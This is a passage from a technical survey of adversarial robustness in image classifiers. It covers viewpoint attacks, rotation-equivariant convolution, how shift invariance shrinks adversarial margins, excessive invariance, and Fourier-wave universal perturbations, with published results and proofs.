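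| Classifier | Random viewpoints | Viewpoint found by search | Same viewpoint, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.0% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.5% | 92% | 88% |

Dong and colleagues filmed eight real objects, each from close to the viewpoint they had found for it. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects and none for the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

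They also collected 10,000 pictures from viewpoints that mislead ResNet-50 and tested 40 classifiers on them. Most of the classifiers scored 70% to 80% on natural views, but the best score on these pictures was 49.85%, by a large ViT. This is a transfer test for every model except ResNet-50, so an attack designed for one of the other models could lower its accuracy further.

### Convolution over four quarter-turns

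Instead of learning rotated kernels from data, a network can make them. In Cohen and Welling's group-equivariant convolution, the layer learns one kernel ψ and applies it in four orientations:

$$[f\star\psi](r,x)=\sum_y f(y)\,\psi\big(R^{-r}(y-x)\big),\qquad r=0,1,2,3,$$

where *R* is a quarter-turn and *x* a position. All four copies share the same nine weights, and each produces its own feature map. At the upright edge above, the copies of the edge kernel give 3, 0, −3 and 0, or 3, 0, 0, 0 after the ReLU. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the responses become 0, 3, 0, 0. Each map has turned with the image and moved one place along the cycle.

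The next layer receives four maps where an ordinary layer receives one, so its kernels have four slices. The layer rotates such a kernel by rotating every slice and moving each one place along the cycle. A kernel that has learned a right-angled corner can then detect it in all four orientations. Cohen and Welling halved the number of kernels to keep the number of weights about the same. Their network still has twice as many feature maps as an ordinary one, and needs roughly four times as many multiplications in every layer after the first.

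Taking the maximum over the four orientations at each position gives one map that turns with the image. Pooling over positions as well makes the network's output the same for all four quarter-turns. Pooling over orientations discards how parts are turned relative to each other, so doing it too early can increase the error. On handwritten digits rotated by random angles, an ordinary CNN had an error of 5.03%. With four orientations, the error was 3.21% when the network pooled over them in every layer and 2.28% when it pooled only at the end. These are average errors over random angles, so they don't measure how the networks perform when an attacker chooses the angle.

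### What the quarter-turns leave out

The guarantee does not cover the angles in between. For the edge at 45 degrees, the four copies give 2, 2, −2 and −2, so the pooled response is 2 instead of 3. Adding more orientations narrows the gap, but the pixel grid limits the improvement. A picture turned by 45 degrees needs values at points between the original pixels. Software estimates them by averaging neighbours, which softens edges, so even a perfectly symmetric network would receive a slightly different picture.

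Stride can break the guarantee for quarter-turns too. A strided kernel treats the two edges of an even-width image differently, so after the image makes a half-turn, the kernel lands on the columns it skipped before.

Resizing has no exact equivalent, because shrinking a picture destroys detail. Layers designed for changes of scale apply the same kernels to several resized copies of the picture, so they cover only those sizes. Changes of perspective are harder still, because once a mug is turned so that its handle is hidden, no rearrangement of the visible pixels can bring the handle back. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* that equivariant networks do not extend to changes of 3D viewpoint.

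One alternative is to generate several versions of the input, use models trained on huge image collections to score how typical each version is, and classify the most typical one. For rotations, this gives the same answer whatever the starting angle, because the set of candidates is the same. For new viewpoints, the result is only approximate, because a generative model has to fill in surfaces hidden in the original image. The method still helped on rendered objects. A fine-tuned version of CLIP lost accuracy steeply as viewpoints became harder, and the method's accuracy on difficult views was 50% higher.

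### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Training on rotated images does not fully replace built-in symmetry. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares ordinary and rotation-equivariant versions of VMamba, a recent alternative to CNNs and transformers, on 100 ImageNet classes. Training with rotations of up to 180 degrees lowered the ordinary version's accuracy on upright images from 88.0% to 86.5%, and its accuracy across the four quarter-turns ranged from 85.0% to 86.5%. The equivariant version stayed between 88.4% and 88.6%. The difference is consistent but small, and these figures are average accuracies at four fixed angles.

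*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that transformers also lack exact rotation equivariance, because the position information added to each patch breaks the symmetry of attention. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), Qiu, Meurer and colleagues asked large vision-language models whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. The table shows how often the models recognised a true copy. Photographs and sketches were rotated by quarter-turns, and handwritten characters from 50 scripts by 10 to 90 degrees.

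| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising the object more than on comparing its geometry. The low scores come partly from a tendency to answer "no", since the models rarely accepted a false match. The test also measures comparison rather than the ability to name a rotated object. All three models are now less capable than the leading ones.

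Objects seen from unusual angles remain difficult for both CNNs and transformers. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested five strong vision networks, including the CNN ConvNeXt and a ViT, on 51 objects. Four networks recognized every upright object and the fifth made one mistake. On unusual poses, people with unlimited viewing time clearly outperformed all five. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), transformers of the DINO family, up to DINOv3, were the best at segmenting objects from unseen camera angles, though all of them still did worse from those angles. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found that most vision-language models judged a robot's progress on a task much worse when the camera angle differed from the demonstration.

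Unlike these tests, *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) searches for the worst view. It generates damaging 3D variations of ordinary photographs to attack models such as OpenCLIP and BLIP. The attack takes about 17 minutes per image on one consumer graphics card, which is practical for a patient attacker. Comparable worst-case figures for the leading models of late 2026 do not seem to exist.

### Equivariant networks under attack

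Built-in symmetry helps networks resist attacks that rotate the image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that rotation-equivariant networks are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks. It is much less certain whether symmetry also protects against pixel changes.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, argue that building symmetry into a network makes it more robust to adversarial attacks. They trained a ten-layer CNN, equivariant to quarter-turn rotations, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and compared it with an ordinary CNN trained with it. When PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, accuracy was 52.4% for the equivariant network and 54.0% for the ordinary one. At 0.05, the figures were 37.8% and 42.1%.

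These results are surprisingly good for a network that wasn't trained on attacks. Like the early results for capsule networks, however, they come only from standard attacks on small images, and an attack designed for the network might do better. The benefit was also inconsistent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images under a weak attack, adding a rotation-equivariant branch to a plain CNN raised its accuracy from 7.3% to 13.6%, but adding a scale-equivariant branch as well lowered it to 3.0%.

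The mathematical argument is weaker than the measurements. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of an equivariant network has the same size at an image and at its rotated copies, but that size need not be small. If a tiny pixel change misleads such a network on an upright image, the same change, rotated with the image, also misleads it in the other three orientations.

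## How built-in invariance can bring adversarial examples closer

A network that ignores an object's position has less information for telling two images apart, which can reduce the pixel change an attacker needs. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues show this effect with two training images, one of a white dot and one of a black dot, both on the same grey background.

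Invariance does help against an attacker who can only shift the image, as Michaeli and Soudry found with their alias-free transformer, but the protection can be limited to certain shifts. In the same tests, networks with adaptive sampling kept their accuracy under every whole-pixel shift but did slightly worse than ordinary networks when the attacker could also use half-pixel shifts.

### The margin between two dots

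A linear classifier multiplies each of the image's *d* pixels by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total, *w·x*, with a threshold. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, a perturbation can change the total by at most its own L2 size. The margin is the smallest gap between the totals of the two classes. If the threshold is in the middle of that gap, an attacker has to change the total by at least half the margin.

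Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1. If the dot always appears at the same pixel, the best classifier puts all its weight on that pixel. The margin is then 1 − (−1) = 2, and the attacker needs a change of size 1, which turns the dot grey.

Now suppose that the classifier must give the same answer for every circular shift of an image. Over all *d* shifts, each pixel meets each weight exactly once, so the average total is

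$$\frac1d\sum_{s}w\cdot x^{s}=\frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

Take an image *x* from the brighter class and an image *y* from the darker one. The lowest total among the shifts of *x* is no higher than their average, and the highest total among the shifts of *y* is no lower than theirs. Weights whose squares add up to 1 have a sum of at most √*d*. Therefore

$$\text{margin}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_i w_i}{d}\Big(\sum_i x_i-\sum_i y_i\Big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_i x_i-\sum_i y_i\Big).$$

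Equal weights of 1/√*d* reach this limit. The best shift-invariant linear classifier therefore measures only mean brightness, and no such classifier can separate two classes that overlap in brightness.

The pixels of the two dot images add up to 1 and −1, so the margin is 2/√*d*, which is about 0.071 for a 28×28 image and 0.009 for a 224×224 image. The attacker needs a change of only half the margin, 0.036 or 0.0045, compared with 1 for the classifier without shift invariance. In the smaller image, darkening every pixel by 1/784 is enough, which is about a sixth of one brightness step in an 8-bit file. An attacker limited to whole steps could instead darken about 128 pixels by one step each, and a person would still see a white dot either way.

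Most of this loss comes from linearity. Shift invariance alone only reduces the distance between the classes from 2 to √2, because a white dot is closer to a black dot at a different pixel than to one at the same pixel. A nonlinear network can keep much of that distance. Suppose one feature map contains max(0, *x* − ½) at every pixel, another contains max(0, −*x* − ½), and the network subtracts the average of the second from the average of the first. The result is positive for a white dot anywhere in the image. A perturbation with an L2 size below ½ cannot push the dot below ½ or any grey pixel below −½, so it cannot change the classification, however large the image is. A CNN can represent this solution with two 1×1 kernels, but training may not find it.

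### What very wide networks learn

If a network has an unlimited number of units, its weights barely move during training, and it behaves like a simpler method called kernel regression. Its output for a new image *z* is a weighted sum of the similarities, *k*, between *z* and each training image. With only two training images, *x* and its negative −*x*, the output is proportional to *k*(*z*, *x*) − *k*(*z*, −*x*).

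Singla and colleagues calculated this difference for two kinds of network. For a fully connected network with two layers it is 2*z·x*, which is linear and has the full margin. In a two-layer convolutional network with circular padding and global average pooling, the similarity is an average over all pairs of small windows, one from each image. With windows of *q* pixels, the difference becomes

$$K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

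The convolutional network therefore classifies by mean brightness, like the best shift-invariant linear classifier, and its margin on the two dots is 2/√*d*.

The theorem covers networks without bias terms, so it excludes the robust solution above, which uses thresholds of ½. It also requires that the pixels of *x* not add up to zero. Ordinary finite networks trained on the two dots gave similar results, although they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The smallest successful perturbation was close to 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√*d* for the CNN.

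### Padding as a dial for invariance

The best-controlled experiment on real images used a network with one convolutional layer of 1,000 kernels, each as large as a 28×28 MNIST digit. Without padding, each kernel fits in only one position, so the network is equivalent to a fully connected one. Circular padding lets the kernels fit in more positions, which makes the network more invariant. Its consistency under shifts rose from 18.1% without padding to 38.4% with 20 pixels of padding and 97.8% with 28. The more invariant networks were less accurate under PGD attacks. All the networks had the same number of weights and the same training data, so neither can explain the difference. But more padding also makes the network average over more positions, and this could have lowered the accuracy instead of the invariance.

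Comparisons of well-known architectures support the same conclusion. In each row of the table, the networks in the middle column were more robust to PGD attacks.

| Images | More robust (consistency) | Less robust (consistency) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet (34.8%), fully connected network (29.2%) | Five ResNets (all above 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78.1%) | Other CNNs, including VGG and ResNets (all above 85%) |
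| ImageNet | Two ViTs (78.1% and 83.5%) | Two ResNets (87.2% and 88.3%) |

These networks differ in much more than invariance. AlexNet is less accurate than the ResNets, has no skip connections and starts with 11×11 kernels. Kernel size alone could matter a lot, as it did in Gavrikov and Keuper's undefended networks. The ViTs and the ResNets in the last row had the same pretraining data, but they process images very differently. Singla and colleagues did weaken one alternative explanation. Other researchers had blamed adversarial examples on batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values, but VGG networks without it were still less robust than AlexNet.

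The attack was also fairly mild, with ten PGD steps from one random starting point, and none of the networks was adversarially trained. The results therefore show how quickly undefended networks fail as the perturbation budget grows, but not whether invariance would still matter in a network trained to resist attacks.

### Waves on which the CNN was more robust

Singla and colleagues then asked when invariance is harmful. They built two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In one, every class consisted of *n* random signals at right angles to each other. Shifting even one signal produces signals that span all 2,000 dimensions, so a shift-invariant network has to handle far more variety than the training set contains. The other dataset had sine and cosine waves of odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine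 of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new dimensions. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation that misled each network.

| Signals and network | *n* = 50 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, CNN | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, CNN | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

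The CNN needed a perturbation less than half as large as the fully connected network did on the random signals, but two to three times as large on the waves. Every wave averages to zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier, which can use only mean brightness, would fail completely on them. The CNN must have used its nonlinearity, so the margin theorem does not describe what CNNs do in general.

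A third dataset suggests that the number of dimensions is not the real cause. In this dataset, all signals in a class shared a component of adjustable strength, which guaranteed a minimum margin between the classes. For a fully connected network and *n* = 200, raising the strength from 0 to 0.3 increased the average perturbation from 0.060 to 0.170, close to the 0.181 for *n* = 50. Invariance probably does harm when the shifted copies of two classes come close together, and little or none when they stay apart. It is still unknown which case applies to photographs, because nobody can list all the dimensions in which photographs of cats and dogs differ.

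### Rotation robustness against pixel robustness

A similar conflict arises with rotations. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary and group-equivariant CNNs on randomly rotated images. As they gradually widened the range of angles, both kinds of network became more robust to rotation but easier to mislead with PGD, and the average distance from images to the decision boundary shrank. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, with larger perturbation budgets making the networks less robust to random rotations and shifts.

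The table gives the accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary CNN, on CIFAR-10. The rotations go up to 180 degrees in either direction, and PGD can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Unchanged images | Random rotations | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Both at once | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
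| Adversarial, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Rotations, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training for one goal and then the other failed because the network lost what it had learned first. Gradually raising both the angles and the pixel budget improved all three figures compared with training at full difficulty from the start, so part of the apparent trade-off came from how the network was trained. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also found that alternating between the two kinds of attack during training was critical for a good balance. Its best jointly trained model still did worse than specialised models in all but one of the settings it covered.

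Kamath and colleagues also proved that a trade-off is unavoidable on an artificial dataset. Each input has one strong value, which matches the label with probability *p*, and *d* noisy values that together carry traces of the label in a fixed pattern. A spatial transformation moves the noisy values around a ring and leaves the strong one in place, like the centre pixel of a rotated image. The proofs in the supplement to *Can we have it all?* let the attacker change each value by up to 4/√*d*, which is enough to reverse every trace. If *S* is a classifier's accuracy on transformed inputs and *A* its accuracy under attack, then

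$$A\le 1-\frac{1-p}{p}\,S.$$

With *p* = 0.7, a classifier that is right on 90% of transformed inputs can be right on at most 61% of attacked ones. The dataset was designed to produce this conflict, so the proof shows that a trade-off can occur but not that one is unavoidable with photographs.

Evidence on equivariant networks is mixed. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found them significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Wang and colleagues argue that equivariant layers make CNNs more robust to pixel changes even without adversarial training, but Kamath and colleagues found that pixel changes misled equivariant networks more easily as the range of rotations in training widened. Both could be right, because building equivariance into a network is different from training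 it on wider rotations.

### When the meaning changes and the output does not

An attacker can also exploit invariance directly, by changing what an image shows without changing the network's classification. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a convolutional network from invertible layers, so it can run backwards. Its output contains as many numbers as the image, but the classifier uses only the first 1,000, which are the class scores. They combined the class scores from one ImageNet photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first.

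The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%, so unusually poor accuracy doesn't explain the failure. A gradient-based version of the attack gave similar results for an ordinary ResNet-152. A fully connected network, which has no convolutions, also had this weakness. It learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a large one with 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing the network's answer.

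They attribute the problem mainly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. Their alternative loss adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to keep information about the label out of those numbers.

Adversarial training can make this kind of error more common. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to it than undefended ones. The cause is a perturbation budget too large for the task. If an image of a 5 lies within the budget of an image of a 3, a network that ignores every change within the budget must classify both as 3s.

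Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it as far as a set limit allowed. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 digits. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the same limit, people agreed on a new label for 88% of them.

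One of the tested networks was mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but it assumes that such changes never alter the digit. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

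Networks trained with budgets below 0.1, which are safe by this standard, were already more vulnerable than an undefended network. With changes limited to 0.3, people gave a new label to 21 automatically altered digits. An undefended network gave the same new label to a third of these, and a network trained against PGD with a budget of 0.3 did so for none. The sample is small, but agreement with the human labels fell steadily as the training budget rose.

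Built-in or trained invariance to position can reduce this error. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits slightly during adversarial training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though still less often than an undefended network's. Once digits can move and turn, a 3 and a 5 can come within 0.4 of each other, so the network can no longer ignore all changes of that size without misclassifying training images. Kamath and colleagues measured the same conflict between geometric and pixel invariance, but here it helps.

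For photographs, the usual perturbation budgets are much smaller, and people rarely see a new object in the altered image. L2 distance is still a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, and random noise with the same L2 norm as that change was imperceptible. They also proved that finding a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using such a distance would make no errors.

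### Networks with random weights

Adversarial examples exist even before training gives a network any features to exploit. The simplest case is a linear classifier with *d* random weights of typical size 1. Its output for an image *x* is typically about as large as ‖*x*‖, the image's L2 length, and the weights together have a length of about √*d*. The shortest perturbation that changes the sign of the output is the ratio of the two,

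$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}\approx\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If they are around 0.5, the image has a length of about 194. Dividing that by √150,528, which is about 388, gives a perturbation with a length of about 0.5. Spread evenly, the perturbation changes each value by 0.0013, a third of one step in an 8-bit file.

Earlier work had established distances of this order for random fully connected networks with several layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the existence proof to convolutional networks, including ones with ReLUs. The proof uses the fact that applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position does not change the probabilities of a random network's outputs. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to the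 border of any region that fills a large share of the space, so a nearby rotated input gets the other answer. However, the *d* in the bound is the number of channels at each position, so the bound is too loose to be useful for an image with three colour channels. The proof also gives no way to find the perturbation.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached a distance of order ‖*x*‖/√*d* with *d* as the total number of input values, provided most of those values are not close to zero. They also proved that one gradient step is enough to find the perturbation. The idea rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The output is at most some constant *a*, the gradient has a length of at least *C*, and the gradient changes by no more than *C*/3 within a distance of 2*a*/*C*. Following the gradient for that distance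 therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a,$$

which reverses its sign. The hard part is bounding how much a random convolution can stretch its input, which they do by splitting the signal into separate frequencies.

This theorem also applies only to some networks. They must have a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, layers that do not widen much, and a number of channels that grows with the logarithm of the number of positions. Three colour channels are too few to meet the last condition. The networks are not shift-invariant, because their last layer is fully connected, so the theorem does not show whether invariance brings adversarial examples closer.

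### What is left for convolution to explain

Adversarial examples evidently don't require convolution, since random fully connected networks have them at essentially the same distance. Convolution more likely affects how far training can increase that distance. Each dot image has length 1, so the distance expected for a random fully connected network is of order 1/√*d*. On the dots, training increased the distance to about 1 for the fully connected network, while it stayed at about 1/√*d* for the shift-invariant CNN. On the waves, however, adversarial examples were further away for the CNN than for the fully connected network after training.

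The effect is probably modest on photographs. In Gavrikov and Keuper's adversarially trained ResNets, which were not fully shift-invariant, replacing zero padding with circular padding lowered accuracy under attack by about five points, far less than the 45 points that adversarial training added for VGG16. A stricter test would adversarially train a fully shift-invariant CNN and an ordinary one of the same size on the same photographs, then attack both with methods designed for each. Singla and colleagues compared only undefended networks, and Kamath and colleagues varied the training more than the architecture.

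## Wave patterns that disturb convolutional layers

Because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in an image, the patterns it amplifies most are regular stripes. This is exactly true only for networks without nonlinear functions, but adding one faint striped pattern to every photograph changed the predictions of four ordinary ImageNet networks for 35% to 50% of images.

### Why stripes keep their shape

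Any image is a sum of waves, which are patterns of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A wave has a direction, a frequency (how often it repeats across the image), a strength and a phase (where its stripes start). The complete set of waves is called the Fourier basis. Low frequencies make up large areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine detail.

A convolution with wrap-around padding can change a wave's strength and phase but not its direction or frequency. For a row of *N* pixels, $e^{2\pi i kx/N}$ is a compact way to write the wave that repeats *k* times, with a cosine and a sine combined in one expression. Convolving it with a kernel *w* gives

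$$\sum_j w(j)\,e^{2\pi i k(x+j)/N}=\Big(\sum_j w(j)\,e^{2\pi i kj/N}\Big)\,e^{2\pi i kx/N}.$$

The bracket is a single complex number, the same at every position *x*. Its magnitude, the gain, is the factor by which the wave grows or shrinks, and its angle is the change in phase.

The same fact appears when the convolution is written as a matrix. For four pixels and the kernel −1, 0, 1,

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\\1&0&-1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\0\\-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2\\0\\-2\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

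Each row of the matrix is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and the waves are its eigenvectors whatever the kernel. Here the matrix doubles the amplitude of the wave 0, 1, 0, −1 and shifts it one place to the left.

A row of eight pixels has five possible frequencies. These are the gains for the edge kernel above, for the blur kernel ¼, ½, ¼, and for the two applied in succession:

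| Repeats across the row | Edge kernel | Blur kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 4 (alternating) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each layer multiplies a wave's amplitude by its own gain, so the gains of successive layers multiply together. The edge kernel alone amplifies the wave with two repeats most, but when a blur comes before it, the wave with one repeat has the larger effect.

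No other pattern of the same L2 size can change the output more than the wave with the largest gain. To see why, write a perturbation δ as a sum of waves of length 1 with coefficients $c_k$. The waves are at right angles to each other both before and after the convolution *M*, so their squared lengths add up. With gains $g_k$,

$$\|M\delta\|^2=\sum_k g_k^2\,|c_k|^2\;\le\;\big(\max_k g_k^2\big)\sum_k|c_k|^2=\big(\max_k g_k^2\big)\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

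Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended the argument to stacks of layers with several channels. The most sensitive direction is still a single wave, with its own strength and phase in each colour channel. Batch normalisation and skip connections don't change this. With stride, the most sensitive direction can be a mixture of a few waves that aliasing makes indistinguishable after downsampling.

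The proofs leave out the ReLU, which mixes frequencies. For example, it turns the wave 0, 1, 0, −1 into 0, 1, 0, 0, which is the original wave at half strength plus a constant and an alternating pattern. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether single waves also disturb real CNNs.

### One wave for every image

Tsuzuku and Sato's single Fourier attack adds the same wave, at a fixed small strength, to every image as a universal perturbation. The wave doesn't have to line up with anything in the picture, because moving it only changes its phase. The attacker tries candidate waves on a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most predicted labels. The search covers two whole numbers, the frequencies along the two axes, instead of 150,528 pixel values. Small kernels respond similarly to similar frequencies, so an attacker could skip many of the candidates.

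On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, the best wave changed the predicted label for 50.7% of images with a DenseNet, 63.3% with LeNet, 72.2% with a VGG network and 82.3% with a Wide ResNet. Random noise within the same limit changed 5.0% to 8.1% of labels. For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used the same wave against all four networks. The table shows the share of labels that changed, again with a limit of 10. The signed wave has only two values, the maximum and the minimum. The last column shows the best of several universal perturbations that other researchers had optimised using a network's weights.

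| Network | Random noise | Wave | Signed wave | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 40.1% | 49.7% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 39.5% | 56.0% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Doubling the limit to 20 raised the wave's rates to between 62.3% and 76.3%, compared with 14.9% to 19.7% for random noise. Within the same limit, a wave's L2 size is about 1.2 times that of uniform random noise, but this difference is much too small to explain the gap. The signed wave's L2 size is about 1.4 times that of the smooth wave, which may be why the signed wave did better.

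Changing one fixed pixel by the maximum amount affected almost no predictions. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack, by contrast, searches for a new pixel and colour for each image.

As a control, Tsuzuku and Sato tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On most datasets it was not especially sensitive to any frequency, and it resisted the waves better than the CNNs did. This fits the theory, since the network's weight matrices are not circulant. But fully connected networks are much less accurate on photographs, and differences in what the two kinds of network had learned could explain part of the result.

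LeNet and DenseNet were generally less sensitive than the other CNNs. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to max pooling, a nonlinear step that mixes waves and that their theory doesn't cover. This explanation is doubtful, because VGG networks normally use max pooling too, and the one they tested was among the most sensitive. A better test would change only the type of pooling in one network.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, independently found that adding certain stronger waves lowered accuracy on ImageNet below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. They also measured sensitivity to each frequency separately, using waves of equal L2 norm. Normally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 greatly reduced sensitivity to high frequencies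 but made the network somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones.

### Small kernels and fine patterns

Circulant matrices explain why wave patterns disturb convolutional layers, but not which waves a trained network will be most sensitive to. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that small kernels bias learning towards high frequencies.

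Their argument starts from the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which means that a kernel that is narrow in space cannot also be narrow in frequency. On the row of eight pixels, the eight-weight kernel 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 has a gain of 4 for the wave with two repeats and 0 for every other frequency. The three-weight kernel −1, 0, 1 also responds most to that wave, but its gain for the neighbouring frequencies is 71% as large. A network with small kernels therefore cannot limit its response to a few low frequencies as easily as one with large kernels.

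The uncertainty principle alone implies only that a small kernel's response spreads across frequencies. A small averaging kernel still responds most strongly to low frequencies. Caro and colleagues state a theorem that smaller kernels shift energy towards high frequencies, but it covers only linear networks, and its proof, in outline, shows that an upper limit on the energy rises, not necessarily the energy itself. Their measurements are more convincing. When they trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with kernels from 3×3 up to the full 32×32, the share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights fell as the kernels grew. The trend was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

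Another experiment used CIFAR-10 images with a hidden signal. Each of the ten classes had its own random pattern, made only of low, middle or high frequencies, and every training and test image in the class contained that pattern. A network could classify every image correctly by detecting these patterns, without recognising any objects. The networks were linear and reached only about 41% accuracy without the hidden signal, so any large gain had to come from the signal.

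The four designs differ in window size and weight sharing. An ordinary convolution has small windows and shares its weights between positions. A full-width convolution also shares weights, but its windows are as large as the image. A locally connected layer has small windows with separate weights at each position, and a fully connected layer has neither small windows nor shared weights. The table combines results from the paper's 2020 version and the version published in 2024 as *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*.

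| Design | Hidden layers | No signal | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernels, shared weights | 1 | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small kernels, shared weights | 3 | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Full-width kernels, shared weights | 1 | 39.8% | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Full-width kernels, shared weights | 3 | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small windows, separate weights | 1 | 40.7% | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
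| Small windows, separate weights | 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 41% | 99.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 41% | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

The hidden signal had a different strength in each band, chosen to make the task hard, so only figures within a column are comparable. In the last two columns, only the network with small kernels, shared weights and three hidden layers learned to use the signal well. The four designs were about equally accurate without the signal, which makes them a much better control than Tsuzuku and Sato's fully connected network. The same CNN did almost as well in the middle band as in the high one, which supports a bias away from low frequencies more than a bias towards the very highest.

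Adversarial perturbations made with PGD followed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where those for networks with small shared kernels contained more high-frequency energy than those for the other designs. The pattern did not hold on MNIST's digits or Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, which contain little useful fine detail. Among networks trained on ImageNet, perturbations for CNNs had the highest frequencies, followed by those for designs that combine attention and convolution, and then those for ViTs.

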